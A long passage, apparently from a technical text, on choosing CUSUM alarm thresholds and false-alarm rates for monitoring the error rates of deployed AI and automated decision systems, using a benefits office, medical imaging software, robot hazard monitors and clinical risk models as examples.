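1. Decide how many false alarms are tolerable, and express this as an average run length to false alarm (ARL0).
2. Decide which rise in risk matters. This fixes how much evidence each audited claim contributes.
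3. Find the threshold h that gives the chosen ARL0.
4. Calculate the detection delay at that threshold and convert it into harm. If the harm is unacceptable, tolerate more false alarms or audit more claims.

Suppose the benefits office accepts one false alarm a year and wants to detect a doubling of the error rate from 2% to 4%. It audits 200 claims a day, or 73,000 a year. If it updates the CUSUM statistic after every claim, ARL0 has to be 73,000 claims.

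### A threshold from Lorden's bound

Lorden's bound guarantees an ARL0 of at least e^h, so h = ln 73,000 = 11.2 meets the office's target. If the error rate doubles, the alarm comes after about 6.4 days, and about 130 additional people receive a harmful decision in that time.

This threshold is much higher than necessary. With h = 11.2, a false alarm would occur about once every 200 years. The bound allows for a separate false alarm from every possible starting claim, but sums starting at neighbouring claims share nearly all their data and usually cross the threshold together.

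If the office instead updates the statistic once a day, ARL0 is 365 days and the same bound gives h = ln 365 = 5.9. The guarantee for that threshold holds only with daily updates, so the meaning of an ARL0 depends on its unit. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies CUSUM to text from a language model, measures ARL0 in tokens, the short pieces of text that such models produce. An ARL0 of 100 tokens means about five false alarms in every 500-token answer.

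### A closer approximation

A better formula follows from the evidence weights. At baseline, the average of e^(evidence) for one claim is exactly 1, because 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1. While the system is healthy, e^S therefore stays level on average. S falls by an average of |μ0| per claim, where μ0 = −0.00634 is the mean evidence per claim at baseline, so e^S − S rises by an average of |μ0| per claim. The floor at zero barely affects this result, because near zero a small change in S changes e^S by almost the same amount.

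The quantity starts at 1, when S is zero, and has reached about e^h − h when the alarm sounds. Dividing the distance by the speed gives

ARL0 ≈ (e^h − h − 1)/|μ0|.

After the change, the average of e^(−evidence) is 1, and the same argument with S + e^(−S) gives

delay ≈ (h − 1 + e^(−h))/μ1,

where μ1 = 0.00793 is the mean evidence per claim at the raised rate. This is the delay when the statistic stands at zero as the change occurs, which is CUSUM's worst case.

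For an ARL0 of 73,000 claims, e^h − h − 1 must equal 463, and trial and error gives h = 6.15. The delay is then 650 claims, or 3.25 days, during which 65 additional harmful errors occur. This delay is about three days shorter than with the threshold from the bound.

Raising h by 1 makes false alarms about 2.7 times rarer and adds 126 claims, or 0.63 days, to the delay. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives the same proportions for CUSUM in general. Making false alarms rare therefore adds fairly little delay. If 3.25 days is still too long, auditing 400 claims a day reduces the delay to 1.8 days, still with one false alarm a year.

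### Correcting for overshoot

The approximation assumes that the statistic equals h exactly when the alarm sounds. But a harmful error adds 0.69 at once, so the statistic usually jumps past h. This makes false alarms rarer than the formula predicts, because a higher total requires stronger evidence.

Statisticians correct for overshoot by adding a constant to h in both formulas, which is 0.23 for the office's evidence weights. One false alarm a year still requires a total of 6.15, so the office can set h at 5.92. The correction matters little here, because with h at 6.15 false alarms would come about every 15 months and the alarm after a real change would come only a few hours later.

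Overshoot past the threshold h matters much more when single observations can move the statistic a long way. For example, suppose the measurements are normally distributed, in units of their standard deviation, and the mean rises by one standard deviation. The evidence from a measurement that is x above the usual mean is x − 0.5, which averages μ0 = −0.5 before the rise and μ1 = 0.5 after it. David Siegmund's correction for this case adds 1.166 to h. The next table compares the formulas with the values in standard CUSUM tables for k = 0.5.

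| | h = 4 | h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ARL0, bound | 55 | 148 |
| ARL0, simple formula | 99 | 285 |
| ARL0, corrected for overshoot | 338 | 938 |
| ARL0, standard tables | 335 | 931 |
| Delay, simple formula | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Delay, corrected for overshoot | 8.3 | 10.3 |
| Delay, standard tables | 8.4 | 10.4 |

The simple formula underestimates ARL0 by a factor of more than three and the delay by about a quarter. With the correction, both come within 1% of the tables. These figures are for a one-sided chart, which detects only rises. A two-sided chart, which also detects falls, raises false alarms twice as often, so its ARL0 is halved, to 168 or 465.

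### Exact calculation and simulation

D. Brook and D. A. Evans published a more exact method in 1972. They treated the CUSUM statistic as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. In the benefits office, a harmful error counts about as much as 34 correct decisions, so the statistic can be measured in steps of one correct decision. A threshold of 5.92 is then 287 steps above zero. If L_i is the average number of claims until a false alarm from step i, then

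L_i = 1 + 0.02 L_(i+34) + 0.98 L_(i−1).

The 1 counts the next claim, on which the decision is a harmful error with probability 2% and correct otherwise. At step zero, a correct decision leaves the statistic at zero, so L_0 takes the place of L_(i−1). Once the statistic reaches the threshold, the remaining time is zero. A computer can quickly solve the resulting 287 equations in 287 unknowns, and L_0 is ARL0. Solving them again with 4% and 96% in place of 2% and 98% gives the delay.

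If the measurements can take any value, the analyst divides the range between zero and h into narrow bins and treats each as a state. Statistics packages often solve a closely related integral equation instead. JMP's *Statistical Details for Average Run Length* (2026) describes a method that evaluates this equation at 24 points.

Simulation needs the least mathematics. The analyst generates random audits at 2%, runs the CUSUM until it raises an alarm, repeats this many times, and averages the run lengths. The analyst then adjusts h and repeats the simulation until the average matches the target ARL0. The standard deviation of the run lengths is about equal to their mean, so 10,000 runs estimate ARL0 to within about 1%, and 100 runs only to within about 10%.

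For some monitors, simulation is the practical way to choose the threshold. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes charts that test whether the odds of a positive finding from medical imaging software have doubled or halved. The expected probability of a finding varies from scan to scan with the patient's age, sex and other data, so no ready formula gives the threshold. An analyst can instead draw patients from past records, simulate a finding for each using that patient's expected probability, and see how often the chart raises a false alarm at a given threshold.

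### Tests on medical software

Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and several universities tested such thresholds on AI for medical images (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2024, *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*). They first simulated a daily performance score that fell from 0.86 to 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.05. They used a two-sided chart and ran each setting 1,000 times.

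The drop is 0.6 standard deviations, so k should be half of that, 0.3. The researchers used 0.6 and 1. The last column of the table gives the delay that the corrected formulas predict for k = 0.3, with h set to produce the same number of false alarms.

| k | h | Days between false alarms | Delay in days | Delay with k = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 404 | 26.5 | 22 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 1,251 | 37.2 | 28 |
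| 1 | 4 | 8,197 | 184 | 39 |
| 1 | 5 | 62,519 | 424 | 50 |

With k = 1, the statistic tends to fall even after the drop in performance, and no choice of h can correct that. An office whose delays are too long should therefore check k before lowering h and accepting more false alarms.

In a second simulation, the score came from a small trained classifier instead of a normal distribution. The delays stayed within 15% of those in the table, but with k = 1, false alarms came six to eight times as often, once in 1,038 days for h = 4 and once in 9,935 days for h = 5. False alarms depend on rare runs of extreme values, where real data differ most from a normal distribution. An ARL0 of many years calculated from a normal distribution is therefore less trustworthy than the delay calculated from the same distribution.

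The next experiment used real mammograms. Applying a noise filter to the images raised a cancer-detection program's specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears, from 0.837 to 0.876. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the chart detected this change after 4.1 days on average and gave a false alarm once in 990 days. Each run had only 60 days before the change, so the 1,000 runs contained about 60 false alarms. With k = 1 and h = 4, the reported interval of 14,979 days between false alarms is based on only four false alarms. The runs also used largely the same patients in a different order, since each included about 12,000 of the 12,800 available examinations.

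*Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis Using CUSUM* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same kind of data, reports an average detection delay of 5 days for a change of 1.5 standard deviations, with 293 days between false alarms. It also reports that the chart tolerates non-normal data fairly well when tuned to small changes. This agrees with the earlier simulations, where the large discrepancies occurred at k = 1.

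FDA staff have put the calculation into a free program called AIM-CU. According to FDA's *AIM-CU documentation*, the program computes the chart's parameters from an acceptable false-alarm rate, then estimates the delay in detecting a given change in performance. Setting the false-alarm rate first is the right order, and the program lets a hospital do this without working through the formulas. The documentation also states that using the program does not imply FDA endorsement or give any advantage in regulatory decisions.

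AIM-CU's *Methods* page lists k = 0.5 and h = 4 as defaults, but users should enter their own false-alarm rate. On a two-sided chart with one measurement a day, the defaults give a false alarm about every five and a half months.

### False alarms over a system's lifetime

ARL0 is an average, and half of all false alarms come well before it. While the system is healthy, the CUSUM statistic keeps returning to zero, and each climb from there has the same small chance of reaching the threshold. The waiting time is therefore close to exponential, and the probability of at least one false alarm within a time T is about

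1 − e^(−T/ARL0).

If ARL0 is one year, this gives a 63% chance of a false alarm in the first year, and the median wait for one is about 253 days. SigmaXL, a maker of statistics software, found the same pattern by simulation, with a median of 255 observations for a chart whose ARL0 is 370.

Managers may misread "one false alarm a year" as meaning no false alarms in the first year. If they want at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over five years, ARL0 has to be 5/(−ln 0.95), or about 97 years. This figure describes the false-alarm rate, not how long the software is expected to run. The next table shows how different targets affect the benefits office, with h corrected for overshoot.

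| Average time between false alarms | h | Chance of a false alarm within five years | Delay after a doubling (days) | Additional harmful errors before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3.5 | nearly 100% | 1.8 | 35 |
| 1 year | 5.9 | 99% | 3.3 | 65 |
| 10 years | 8.2 | 39% | 4.7 | 94 |
| 97 years | 10.5 | 5% | 6.1 | 123 |
| 500 years | 12.1 | 1% | 7.2 | 143 |

Reducing false alarms from one a year to a 5% chance of any in five years delays detection by 2.9 days, which means 58 more harmful errors each time the harmful error rate doubles. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens after an alarm. If someone just looks at the last few audits, a false alarm a year does little damage. If the office suspends the software and 1,000 claims a day wait for a caseworker, it may prefer the longer detection delay.

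The long intervals in the table rest on the assumptions that the baseline is exactly 2% and that claims are independent. Nobody can check a 500-year average against experience, and a small error in the assumed baseline would change it considerably.

### A fleet of systems

Suppose a ministry monitors 500 such systems, each of which has its own audits and produces one false alarm a year. The ministry then gets 500 false alarms a year, or about 1.4 a day. If each system has a real doubling once every five years, there are also 100 real alarms a year, so five out of six alarms are false.

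To get one false alarm a year from the whole fleet, the ministry has to give each system an ARL0 of 500 years. This adds 3.9 days to the detection delay and 78 harmful errors for every real doubling. A compromise is one false alarm a month from the fleet, which requires an ARL0 of about 42 years for each system and adds 2.3 days to the delay.

The ministry can detect some faults sooner if the systems run the same software. A faulty release would raise the error rate in all of them at once, and a single CUSUM on the combined audits would detect a doubling after about 1,400 claims, even with a threshold that allows only one false alarm a year. The fleet audits 100,000 claims a day, so the alarm would come within the first few per cent of a day's audits. The combined CUSUM would miss a fault in one office because it pools the results, so the ministry should also run the separate CUSUMs and give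 them the higher thresholds.

### Weighing false alarms against delay

When Page introduced CUSUM, he saw both run lengths in terms of cost. For a factory, a false alarm meant paying to stop and look for a fault, and a late alarm meant scrap. The manual for the statistics package SAS lists three main ways to plan a CUSUM. An economic design sets h and k from such costs, while the other two start from run lengths or error probabilities.

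The benefits office can do a simple version of this calculation by hand. Suppose that investigating a false alarm costs €5,000, that a harmful error does €1,000 of damage, and that the error rate doubles once in five years. Raising h by one unit delays each real alarm by 0.63 days, which allows 12.6 more harmful errors. These do €12,600 of damage, or about €2,500 a year when spread over the five years. At the best threshold, a small rise in h saves as much on false alarms as it adds in damage from delay. This happens when false alarms cost €2,500 a year, which is one false alarm every two years, so the best ARL0 is two years.

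If a false alarm costs ten times as much, the best ARL0 is also ten times as long, but the delay grows by only a day and a half. The office doesn't need precise figures, because halving or doubling the ARL0 of two years raises the combined cost of false alarms and delay by less than 5%. The harder problem is that the office pays for the investigations while claimants suffer the harmful errors, so the people who choose the threshold will set it too high if they count only their own costs.

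Investigators' time is often the tightest limit. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* points out that after an alarm about a hospital's AI, the developer, clinicians, IT staff and statisticians must work together to find the cause.

People also stop responding when most alarms turn out to be false, which doctors and engineers call alarm fatigue. Suppose the office uses the threshold for one false alarm a year, and staff dismiss half of all alarms and reset the statistic to zero. After a real doubling, it takes two alarms on average before someone acts, so the delay grows from 3.3 to 6.5 days. The threshold for one false alarm in 97 years has a delay of 6.1 days, so it is about as fast if staff act on every alarm.

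### A raised start after launch or repair

Like the time-decayed score, the CUSUM statistic can have a head start in case a new release or repair is faulty from the first day. James Lucas and Ronald Crosier proposed this in 1982, typically with a starting value of half the threshold. Engineers call it a fast initial response. According to iTeh's *Control charts*, the international standard for CUSUM charts includes it.

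If the statistic starts at s, the delay before an alarm is approximately (h − s + e^(−h) − e^(−s))/μ1, where h is the threshold. With h = 6.15 and s = h/2, a system with a 4% error rate from the beginning triggers the alarm after 1.9 days, instead of 3.3 days when the statistic starts at 0. The earlier alarm prevents about 27 harmful errors.

If the system is healthy, the probability of a false alarm before the statistic first returns to zero is (e^s − 1)/(e^h − 1), or about 4%. The statistic usually returns to zero within two or three days, and ARL0 falls by about 4%. These effects are small, so the office should use a raised start whenever it launches or repairs the software.

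### Thresholds from recorded normal operation

The formulas require a known probability for every observation. Many monitors instead use a neural network's risk score, which is not a log-likelihood ratio and has an unknown distribution. In that case, an operator can record the score during normal operation, run the CUSUM on the recording, and choose a threshold that the CUSUM statistic rarely crosses.

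Kang and Seo (2026), in *CUSP*, do this for an off-road robot. They trained a network on recordings in which a human had taken over the controls. Three annotators watched each recording and marked the moment when continuing along the path would lead into a hazard, which generally came before the takeover. The network uses the camera image, the planned path and the speed to estimate the risk that such a moment will come within the next four seconds.

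The scale of this score differs between sites, so the system first subtracts the median score of normal driving at the site and divides by a measure of its spread. The result is z_t, and the alarm uses

C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + z_t − 3).

A camera frame raises the statistic only if its score is more than three units of spread above the median, and about 97% of normal frames are below that level. After an alarm, the statistic returns to zero. Kang and Seo set the threshold h separately for each site, using the first two minutes of normal driving to find the lowest value that the statistic crosses no more than ten times an hour. Ten false alarms an hour would be far too many for a benefits office but may be tolerable for an operator watching a robot on rough ground.

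The system gave a timely alarm for 85 of 142 hazards at five sites that were not in its training data. The best of nine other methods, with thresholds set for the same false-alarm budget, gave timely alarms for 26. In 64 of the 85 cases, the system's alarm came more than two seconds before the human took over.

Another test kept the network's scores and changed only the rule that turned them into alarms.

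| Rule | Hazards detected, of 142 | False alarms per hour, lowest and highest site |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 85 | 7.3 to 12.9 |
| Limit on the current score | 53 | 0 to 17.8 |
| Exponentially weighted average (λ = 0.3) | 37 | 5.7 to 15.9 |
| Sum over the last eight frames | 26 | 5.7 to 14.7 |

Hazards raised the score weakly over several seconds, which suits CUSUM. The comparison with the time-decayed average is less conclusive, because Kang and Seo report it for only one decay factor, with a half-life of about one second at two frames a second. The average might have done better with a longer half-life.

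The false-alarm rates are close to the budget of ten an hour, even though the thresholds were set from very little data. A single crossing in a two-minute recording amounts to 30 an hour, so the rule sets h just above the highest value in the recording. It would do the same for a budget of five or twenty. The rates are based on 32 false alarms across all five sites. The site with 12.9 an hour had two in nine minutes, which is consistent with a true rate from about 2 to 47 an hour.

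Setting a threshold for rare false alarms requires a much longer recording. For one false alarm a year, the benefits office would need many years of healthy audits to count enough crossings, and its software would probably change in that time. It can instead draw whole weeks at random from one healthy year and join them into a long artificial history. Weeks are better than single days because they preserve some of the similarity between neighbouring days, which makes false alarms more frequent. The artificial history can't include kinds of bad week that didn't occur in the recorded year, so the office should set the threshold somewhat higher than the value this method gives.

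### Thresholds that change during a task

A constant threshold suits a system whose normal risk looks about the same at any time. But when a robot arm puts a cup on a shelf, grasping the cup looks riskier than approaching it, even when nothing goes wrong. *REAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the threshold vary over the course of a task.

The ReAP monitor computes one risk score from the current camera image and another from a prediction of what the robot's next actions will lead to. It gives an alarm when either score reaches its threshold. The thresholds come from scores recorded in successful runs that were not used for training. ReAP aligns these runs by time step, by the share of the task completed, or by a fixed number of stages, and calculates a threshold for each point. Aligning by share completed compares the same points in the task even when some runs are slower,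 but a deployed monitor then needs an estimate of how long the current run will last.

The limit can be calculated pointwise or as a functional band. A pointwise limit might be the level that 5% of successful runs exceed at a given moment. If different runs exceed it at different moments, far more than 5% of successful runs will set off an alarm at some point. A functional band is wide enough that only about 5% of successful runs ever leave it during the task. A daily false-alarm rate differs in the same way from the chance of a false alarm over a system's lifetime. Since a robot's task has an end, its operator can directly limit the share of runs with a false alarm and doesn't need ARL0.

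In one simulated test, a robot controlled by the OpenVLA model completed 53.6% of its tasks. In the failed runs, ReAP first raised an alarm 33% of the way through on average, counting a missed failure as 100%. The next fastest method averaged 60%. ReAP's balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of failed and successful runs it judged correctly, was 77%, compared with 81% for FIPER, a slower method. These figures compare complete monitors, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the changing thresholds and how much from better risk scores.

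## When the normal risk level is uncertain or moving

The alarm threshold of 5.92 gives the benefits office one false alarm a year if its normal error rate stays at exactly 2%. Few offices know their normal rate that precisely, and the rate can change for reasons unrelated to a fault.

### A baseline estimated from data

Suppose the office estimated the 2% baseline from 2,000 audits, which is ten days of work. The estimate's standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98/2,000) = 0.0031, or 0.31 percentage points, and about one such estimate in three differs from the true rate by more than that. In the next table, the office has set its CUSUM for a rise from 2% to 4%, but the true baseline is different.

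| True baseline | Average time between false alarms | Delay after this rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | about 6.5 years | 5.7 days |
| 2.0% | 1 year | 3.3 days |
| 2.3% | about 80 days | 2.2 days |
| 2.6% | about 4 weeks | 1.7 days |

Underestimating the normal rate by one standard error cuts ARL0 from a year to 80 days. If the true rate is 2.3%, the CUSUM statistic still falls on average, but by 0.84 a day instead of 1.27, and the chance that random variation carries it to the threshold depends exponentially on that slope. If the true rate is 1.7%, the monitor raises fewer false alarms, but the office needs almost six days to notice a doubling.

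If the baseline is wrong, the recorded error rate will differ from it from the first day of monitoring, rather than starting to differ at a later date, as it would after a real change. After 100 days the office has 20,000 audits, whose average has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, so a true rate of 2.3% is easy to distinguish from the baseline. The office should compare the average with the baseline on fixed dates, because a baseline that is too high causes no alarms to prompt a check.

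More data help only slowly. To get the standard error down to 0.05 points, the office would need 78,400 audits, or 13 months' worth, and an error of that size still shortens ARL0 by about a quarter. It is cheaper to set the baseline one standard error higher, at 2.3%, and recalculate the threshold. The office then detects a rise to 4% after 4.5 days instead of 3.3, and gets at most one false alarm a year as long as the true baseline is no higher than 2.3%. (Betting methods, which need only an upper limit on the normal risk, avoid part of the problem.)

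Whether an alarm is correct also depends on where the 2% came from. If management chose it as the highest rate it would accept, a system that has always run at 2.3% is over that limit, and the alarm is correct.

### Days that resemble each other

The threshold formulas treat claims as independent, but difficult batches make neighbouring days similar. Bad days then come in runs, which push the CUSUM statistic higher than isolated bad days would. If the correlation between neighbouring days is 0.3, the value used earlier for the time-decayed score, a rough calculation gives a false alarm every month or two instead of every year, even if the average rate is exactly 2%.

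The office can use records from a healthy period to check whether daily counts depend on each other. It can calculate the correlation between each day's count and the next day's. With 100 independent days, this correlation lies between −0.2 and 0.2 about 95% of the time. The office can also compare the variance of weekly totals with the variance of daily counts. The weekly variance is seven times the daily variance if days are independent, and almost twelve times if neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.3.

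A threshold set from whole weeks of recorded normal operation already allows for most of the correlation between successive days. The office could instead forecast each day's count from the previous day's and run the CUSUM on the forecast errors, which are close to independent. But the forecasts also adapt to a fault. With a correlation of 0.3, they include 30% of a lasting rise from its second day on, so only 70% of the rise appears in the errors.

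Weekly cycles cause a similar problem. Suppose the error rate is 3.2% on Mondays and 1.8% on other days, which averages 2%. The statistic climbs by 0.44 on a normal Monday and falls by 1.55 on every other day, so false alarms cluster around Mondays. The office will have too few alarms to notice the pattern, but a year of audits includes 10,400 Monday claims, enough to estimate the Monday rate to within about 0.17 percentage points.

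The remedy is to give Mondays their own baseline and test for a rise from 3.2% to 6.4%. A correct decision on a Monday then subtracts 0.034 from the CUSUM instead of 0.021. Before doing this, someone should find out why Mondays are worse, because a separate baseline makes those extra errors part of the normal level.

### Adjusting for the risk of each case

A baseline can vary from case to case as well as from day to day. A hospital that takes on sicker patients will have more deaths even if its surgeons work as well as before. *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine* points out that a standard CUSUM may then signal a change in surgical performance when only the patients have changed. In 2000, Stefan Steiner and colleagues published a CUSUM that compares each outcome with the patient's own predicted risk.

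Their test looks for a change in the odds of harm, p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted risk of the case. Odds are more convenient than probabilities, because a risk of 60% can't double but its odds can. If the odds double, the risk rises from p to 2p/(1 + p), and the log-likelihood ratios are

- ln(2/(1 + p)) for a harmful outcome
- −ln(1 + p) for a harmless one

Consider the claimants from the earlier example, with an error rate of 11.5% for people with irregular incomes and 1.5% for everyone else.

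| | Predicted risk 1.5% | Predicted risk 11.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful error | +0.68 | +0.58 |
| Correct decision | −0.015 | −0.109 |

An error in a difficult case counts slightly less than an error in an easy case because it is less surprising. A correct decision in a difficult case counts about seven times as much as a correct decision in an easy case.

When the large employer closed, the growing share of difficult claims doubled the overall error rate to 4%. An ordinary CUSUM would climb by 1.59 a day and soon raise an alarm. The risk-adjusted statistic would fall by 2.1 a day on average, because the software still handles each kind of claim as well as before. If the odds of an error double for both kinds of claim while the mix stays the same, the adjusted statistic climbs by 1.4 a day.

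As long as the predicted risks are correct, the average of e^(evidence) is exactly 1 for a case with any p. Lorden's bound of e^h therefore holds for any mix of cases. But the exact ARL0 depends on the mix, so the office has to find it by simulation.

Risk-adjusted CUSUM is common in research on surgery. *Risk-adjusted monitoring of surgical performance* uses the example of 6,994 operations at a British heart-surgery centre between 1992 and 1998. Hospitals often prefer a simpler chart, the variable life-adjusted display, which plots the running difference between expected and actual deaths. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, found in simulations that the risk-adjusted CUSUM was much better at detecting changes in the rate of adverse events. They suggest that hospitals that keep the display should run the CUSUM in the background to produce the alarms. This makes sense because surgeons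 have to understand the chart they look at. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, likewise argue that a tool for surgeons must balance statistical rigour with usability.

With risk adjustment, the baseline depends on the risk predictions. If they put the risk of an error on difficult claims at 8% when it is really 11.5%, any increase in such claims will make the software seem to be getting worse. The predictions should use only facts fixed before the decision. The office should not keep refitting them to recent errors, or they will start to predict the new errors too.

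The adjusted statistic also stays low even when the new mix causes 20 more people a day to receive a harmful decision. The office should therefore run the ordinary CUSUM alongside it. If only the ordinary CUSUM raises an alarm, the most likely cause is a change in the mix.

### Predictions that change the outcome

Hospitals predict risk so that doctors can act on it. TREWS, an early-warning system for sepsis, estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care, and doctors are more likely to give antibiotics to the patients it flags. Suppose 100 patients have a correctly predicted risk of 40%. If doctors give antibiotics to 80 of them and this halves their risk, 24 patients go into shock instead of 40. The model then appears to overestimate the risk, although its predictions were correct for what would have happened without the antibiotics.

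*Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) presents a CUSUM for this situation. Performativity is the paper's term for predictions that alter the outcome they predict. Monitoring only untreated patients is a flawed remedy because they are mostly patients with low predicted risks, and their mix changes as doctors' trust in the model changes.

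For example, suppose a hospital has 900 patients with a 5% risk of shock and 100 with a 40% risk. If doctors treat nobody, 8.5% of the patients go into shock. If doctors come to trust the model and treat 80 of the high-risk patients, the rate among the untreated drops to 5.8%, even though the patients and the model haven't changed. The rates among untreated patients at each level of predicted risk are still 5% and 40%, so Feng and colleagues monitor the relation between predicted and actual risk instead of the overall rate.

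This works under either of two assumptions:

- **Conditional exchangeability:** among patients with the same predicted risk, the treated and untreated would have fared equally well without treatment. This holds if doctors decide on the basis of the prediction alone. If they also use other recorded facts, such as age, the monitor has to compare patients who match on those facts too.
- **Time-constant selection bias:** doctors may also react to things nobody records, such as how ill a patient looks, but the resulting bias must not change over time. Suppose untreated patients with a predicted risk of 40% have a rate of only 30%, because doctors pick out the sickest for treatment. If the true risk rises to 50% and the bias stays at 10 points, the untreated rate rises to 40%. The monitor has the level wrong but measures the change correctly.

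Neither assumption is easy to verify, because nobody sees how treated patients would have fared without treatment. Both fail when a doctor begins to distrust the model and relies more on her own impression. An earlier version of the study, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022), simulated a change in doctors' behaviour that partly masked a real decline in the model's performance. When both happened at once, the monitor's chance of detecting the decline dropped by 30%.

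The benefits office has the same problem if caseworkers correct doubtful claims before the audit. The office can avoid this problem by having the auditors judge the software's original decisions.

### A CUSUM with moving limits

An ordinary CUSUM needs a known baseline and a chosen size of change, but the score-based CUSUM of Feng and colleagues needs neither. The score here is the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to a possible shift in the risk. In a logistic model, it is the difference between the outcome (1 or 0) and the expected probability, with that difference multiplied by the variables that describe the patient. For a patient with an expected risk of 20%, the difference is 0.8 if the adverse event occurs and −0.2 if it does not. The scores average zero while the model is right.

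For each possible starting time, the chart adds up the scores from then to the present, and it takes the total furthest from zero. It therefore reacts to falls in risk as well as rises. With several variables, it can also detect a shift that affects only some risk levels. If the baseline is unknown, each patient's expected probability is estimated from earlier patients only, so that a patient's own outcome doesn't influence the standard used to judge it.

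The alarm limit changes over time, and a computer recalculates it as follows:

1. It takes the patients who have actually arrived and simulates their outcomes thousands of times, assuming no change.
2. It calculates the chart for each simulated history, including the uncertainty from estimating the baseline.
3. It sets the current limit so that a planned share of these histories crosses it at this step, and removes those that do.

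Suppose a hospital monitors 600 patients in batches of ten and tolerates a 10% chance of a false alarm over the whole period. Spread evenly over the 60 checks, this chance is about 0.17% per check, so the limit is set so that five of 3,000 simulated histories cross it each time. If doctors start treating more high-risk patients, the simulations use the new mix of untreated patients, and the limit adapts. This controls the probability of a false alarm over a fixed period rather than the ARL0, and the hospital has to plan a new period when this one ends.

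When the baseline is estimated, the guarantee is exact only for large samples. In the 2022 simulations, the false alarm rate exceeded the planned 10% when the initial healthy sample was small, and fell to 10% as that sample grew. The method also assumes that outcomes arrive immediately.

### Too much trust hides a decline

Feng and colleagues then simulated three levels of trust in the model, ranging from low, where treatment hardly depended on the prediction, to high, where the prediction almost determined it. The true risk changed most for the patients with the highest predicted risk. Greater trust made this change harder to detect because doctors treated those patients, which removed them from the monitored group.

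The researchers compared their score-based CUSUM with one that gives more weight to untreated patients who had a high chance of treatment, so that they represent similar patients who were treated. At high trust, a few patients carry enormous weights, and this weighted CUSUM never detected the change, even though it used the true treatment probabilities, which no hospital would know. The score-based CUSUM did better than its rivals at low and medium trust, and about as well as a much slower Bayesian method at high trust.

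Trust does not always harm monitoring. In the 2022 version, Feng and colleagues also simulated a change that was equally large among low-risk and high-risk patients. Trust made little difference here and may have shortened the delay, since the untreated group contained more of the low-risk patients whose risk had changed. A hospital that expects a decline among patients who nearly always receive treatment therefore needs additional data. The researchers mention randomly withholding the model's recommendation from some patients, where that is ethical.

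### Nausea after surgery during COVID-19

Feng and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, using records of 2,434 patients from the University of California, San Francisco. They trained the model on data from January 2018 to May 2019 and then left it unchanged. They used the next 200 patients as the baseline and began monitoring in mid-December 2019, allowing a 20% probability of a false alarm. They counted patients who received at least two anti-nausea drugs as treated.

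The chart raised an alarm in late 2020. According to the 2022 version, it had started to climb in May, which suggests that the change began then and took about half a year to detect. The researchers give three possible causes: the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave the drugs, the pandemic had changed who had surgery, and the virus had affected many patients' health.

The timing is plausible, but this is a single alarm from a chart with a one-in-five chance of a false alarm. The analysis also assumes conditional exchangeability, which a change in how doctors give the drugs could violate, so the alarm may partly reflect treatment decisions instead of a worse model.

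In a second run, they retrained the model after every ten patients, using 40% of the data for retraining and 60% for monitoring. The chart raised no alarm. The 2024 version reports that the model's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, rose from 0.54 to 0.59 (from 0.59 to 0.63 in the 2022 version). Random ranking would score 0.5, so the model remained weak.

The two runs are hard to compare. Less data was available for monitoring the retrained model, so collecting its 200 baseline patients took from July 2019 to October 2020. Its baseline therefore included the first months of the pandemic, and monitoring began after the change that the other chart had dated to May. The absence of an alarm shows that the retrained model was stable from October 2020 on, but not that retraining had kept it stable during the spring.

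### Planned updates

After an update, a team has to decide separately whether to reset the CUSUM statistic and whether to change the baseline. Feng and colleagues describe the usual routine in hospitals, where a team finds the cause of an alarm, corrects it (for example, by updating the model), and then resets the monitor. Resetting the statistic after a repair is sensible because its evidence concerns a version no longer in use, but changing the baseline is much riskier.

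Suppose each new release of the benefits software adds 0.2 points to the error rate, and the office measures a new baseline after each one. The CUSUM then tests for a doubling from 2.2%, then from 2.4%, and so on. After ten releases the rate is 4%, twice the level that management accepted, but no single increase was large enough to push the CUSUM toward an alarm. If the office instead keeps the original baseline of 2% and tests for 4%, the fifth release raises the rate to 3%, above the reference value of 2.89%, and the statistic then climbs on average until it reaches the threshold.

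Resetting the statistic too often has a similar effect. If the error rate rises to 3%, the expected statistic gains only about 0.16 a day, so a reset with every weekly release would usually erase the evidence long before the statistic reached 5.92. An office with frequent small releases should reset the statistic only for repairs and major new versions.

It is reasonable to change the baseline when parliament amends the entitlement rules, auditors adopt a new definition of harm, or management knowingly accepts a different error rate. Each of these is a decision that somebody can sign and date. If the baseline instead moves automatically with every release, nobody decides whether it should change.

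A release can also improve the software. If the error rate drops to 1.5% and later returns to 2%, performance has worsened, but a CUSUM with the original baseline will not detect it. The office can run a second CUSUM with a baseline from the first weeks of the new version. The original CUSUM monitors whether the risk is still acceptable, and the second monitors whether the new version's error rate has changed since those first weeks.

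Continual retraining leaves no clear boundary between versions. It can also correct the model before the monitor detects a shift, as Feng and colleagues found in simulations. After a large shift, the monitor raised an alarm before retraining had corrected the model, but the median alarm came 80 observations later than it did without retraining. After a smaller shift, the alarm came in fewer than half of the runs, often because the model had already recovered. In that case, the lack of an alarm is a good sign, provided that the baseline is the original standard of accuracy rather than the latest model's accuracy.

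### Baselines that follow the data

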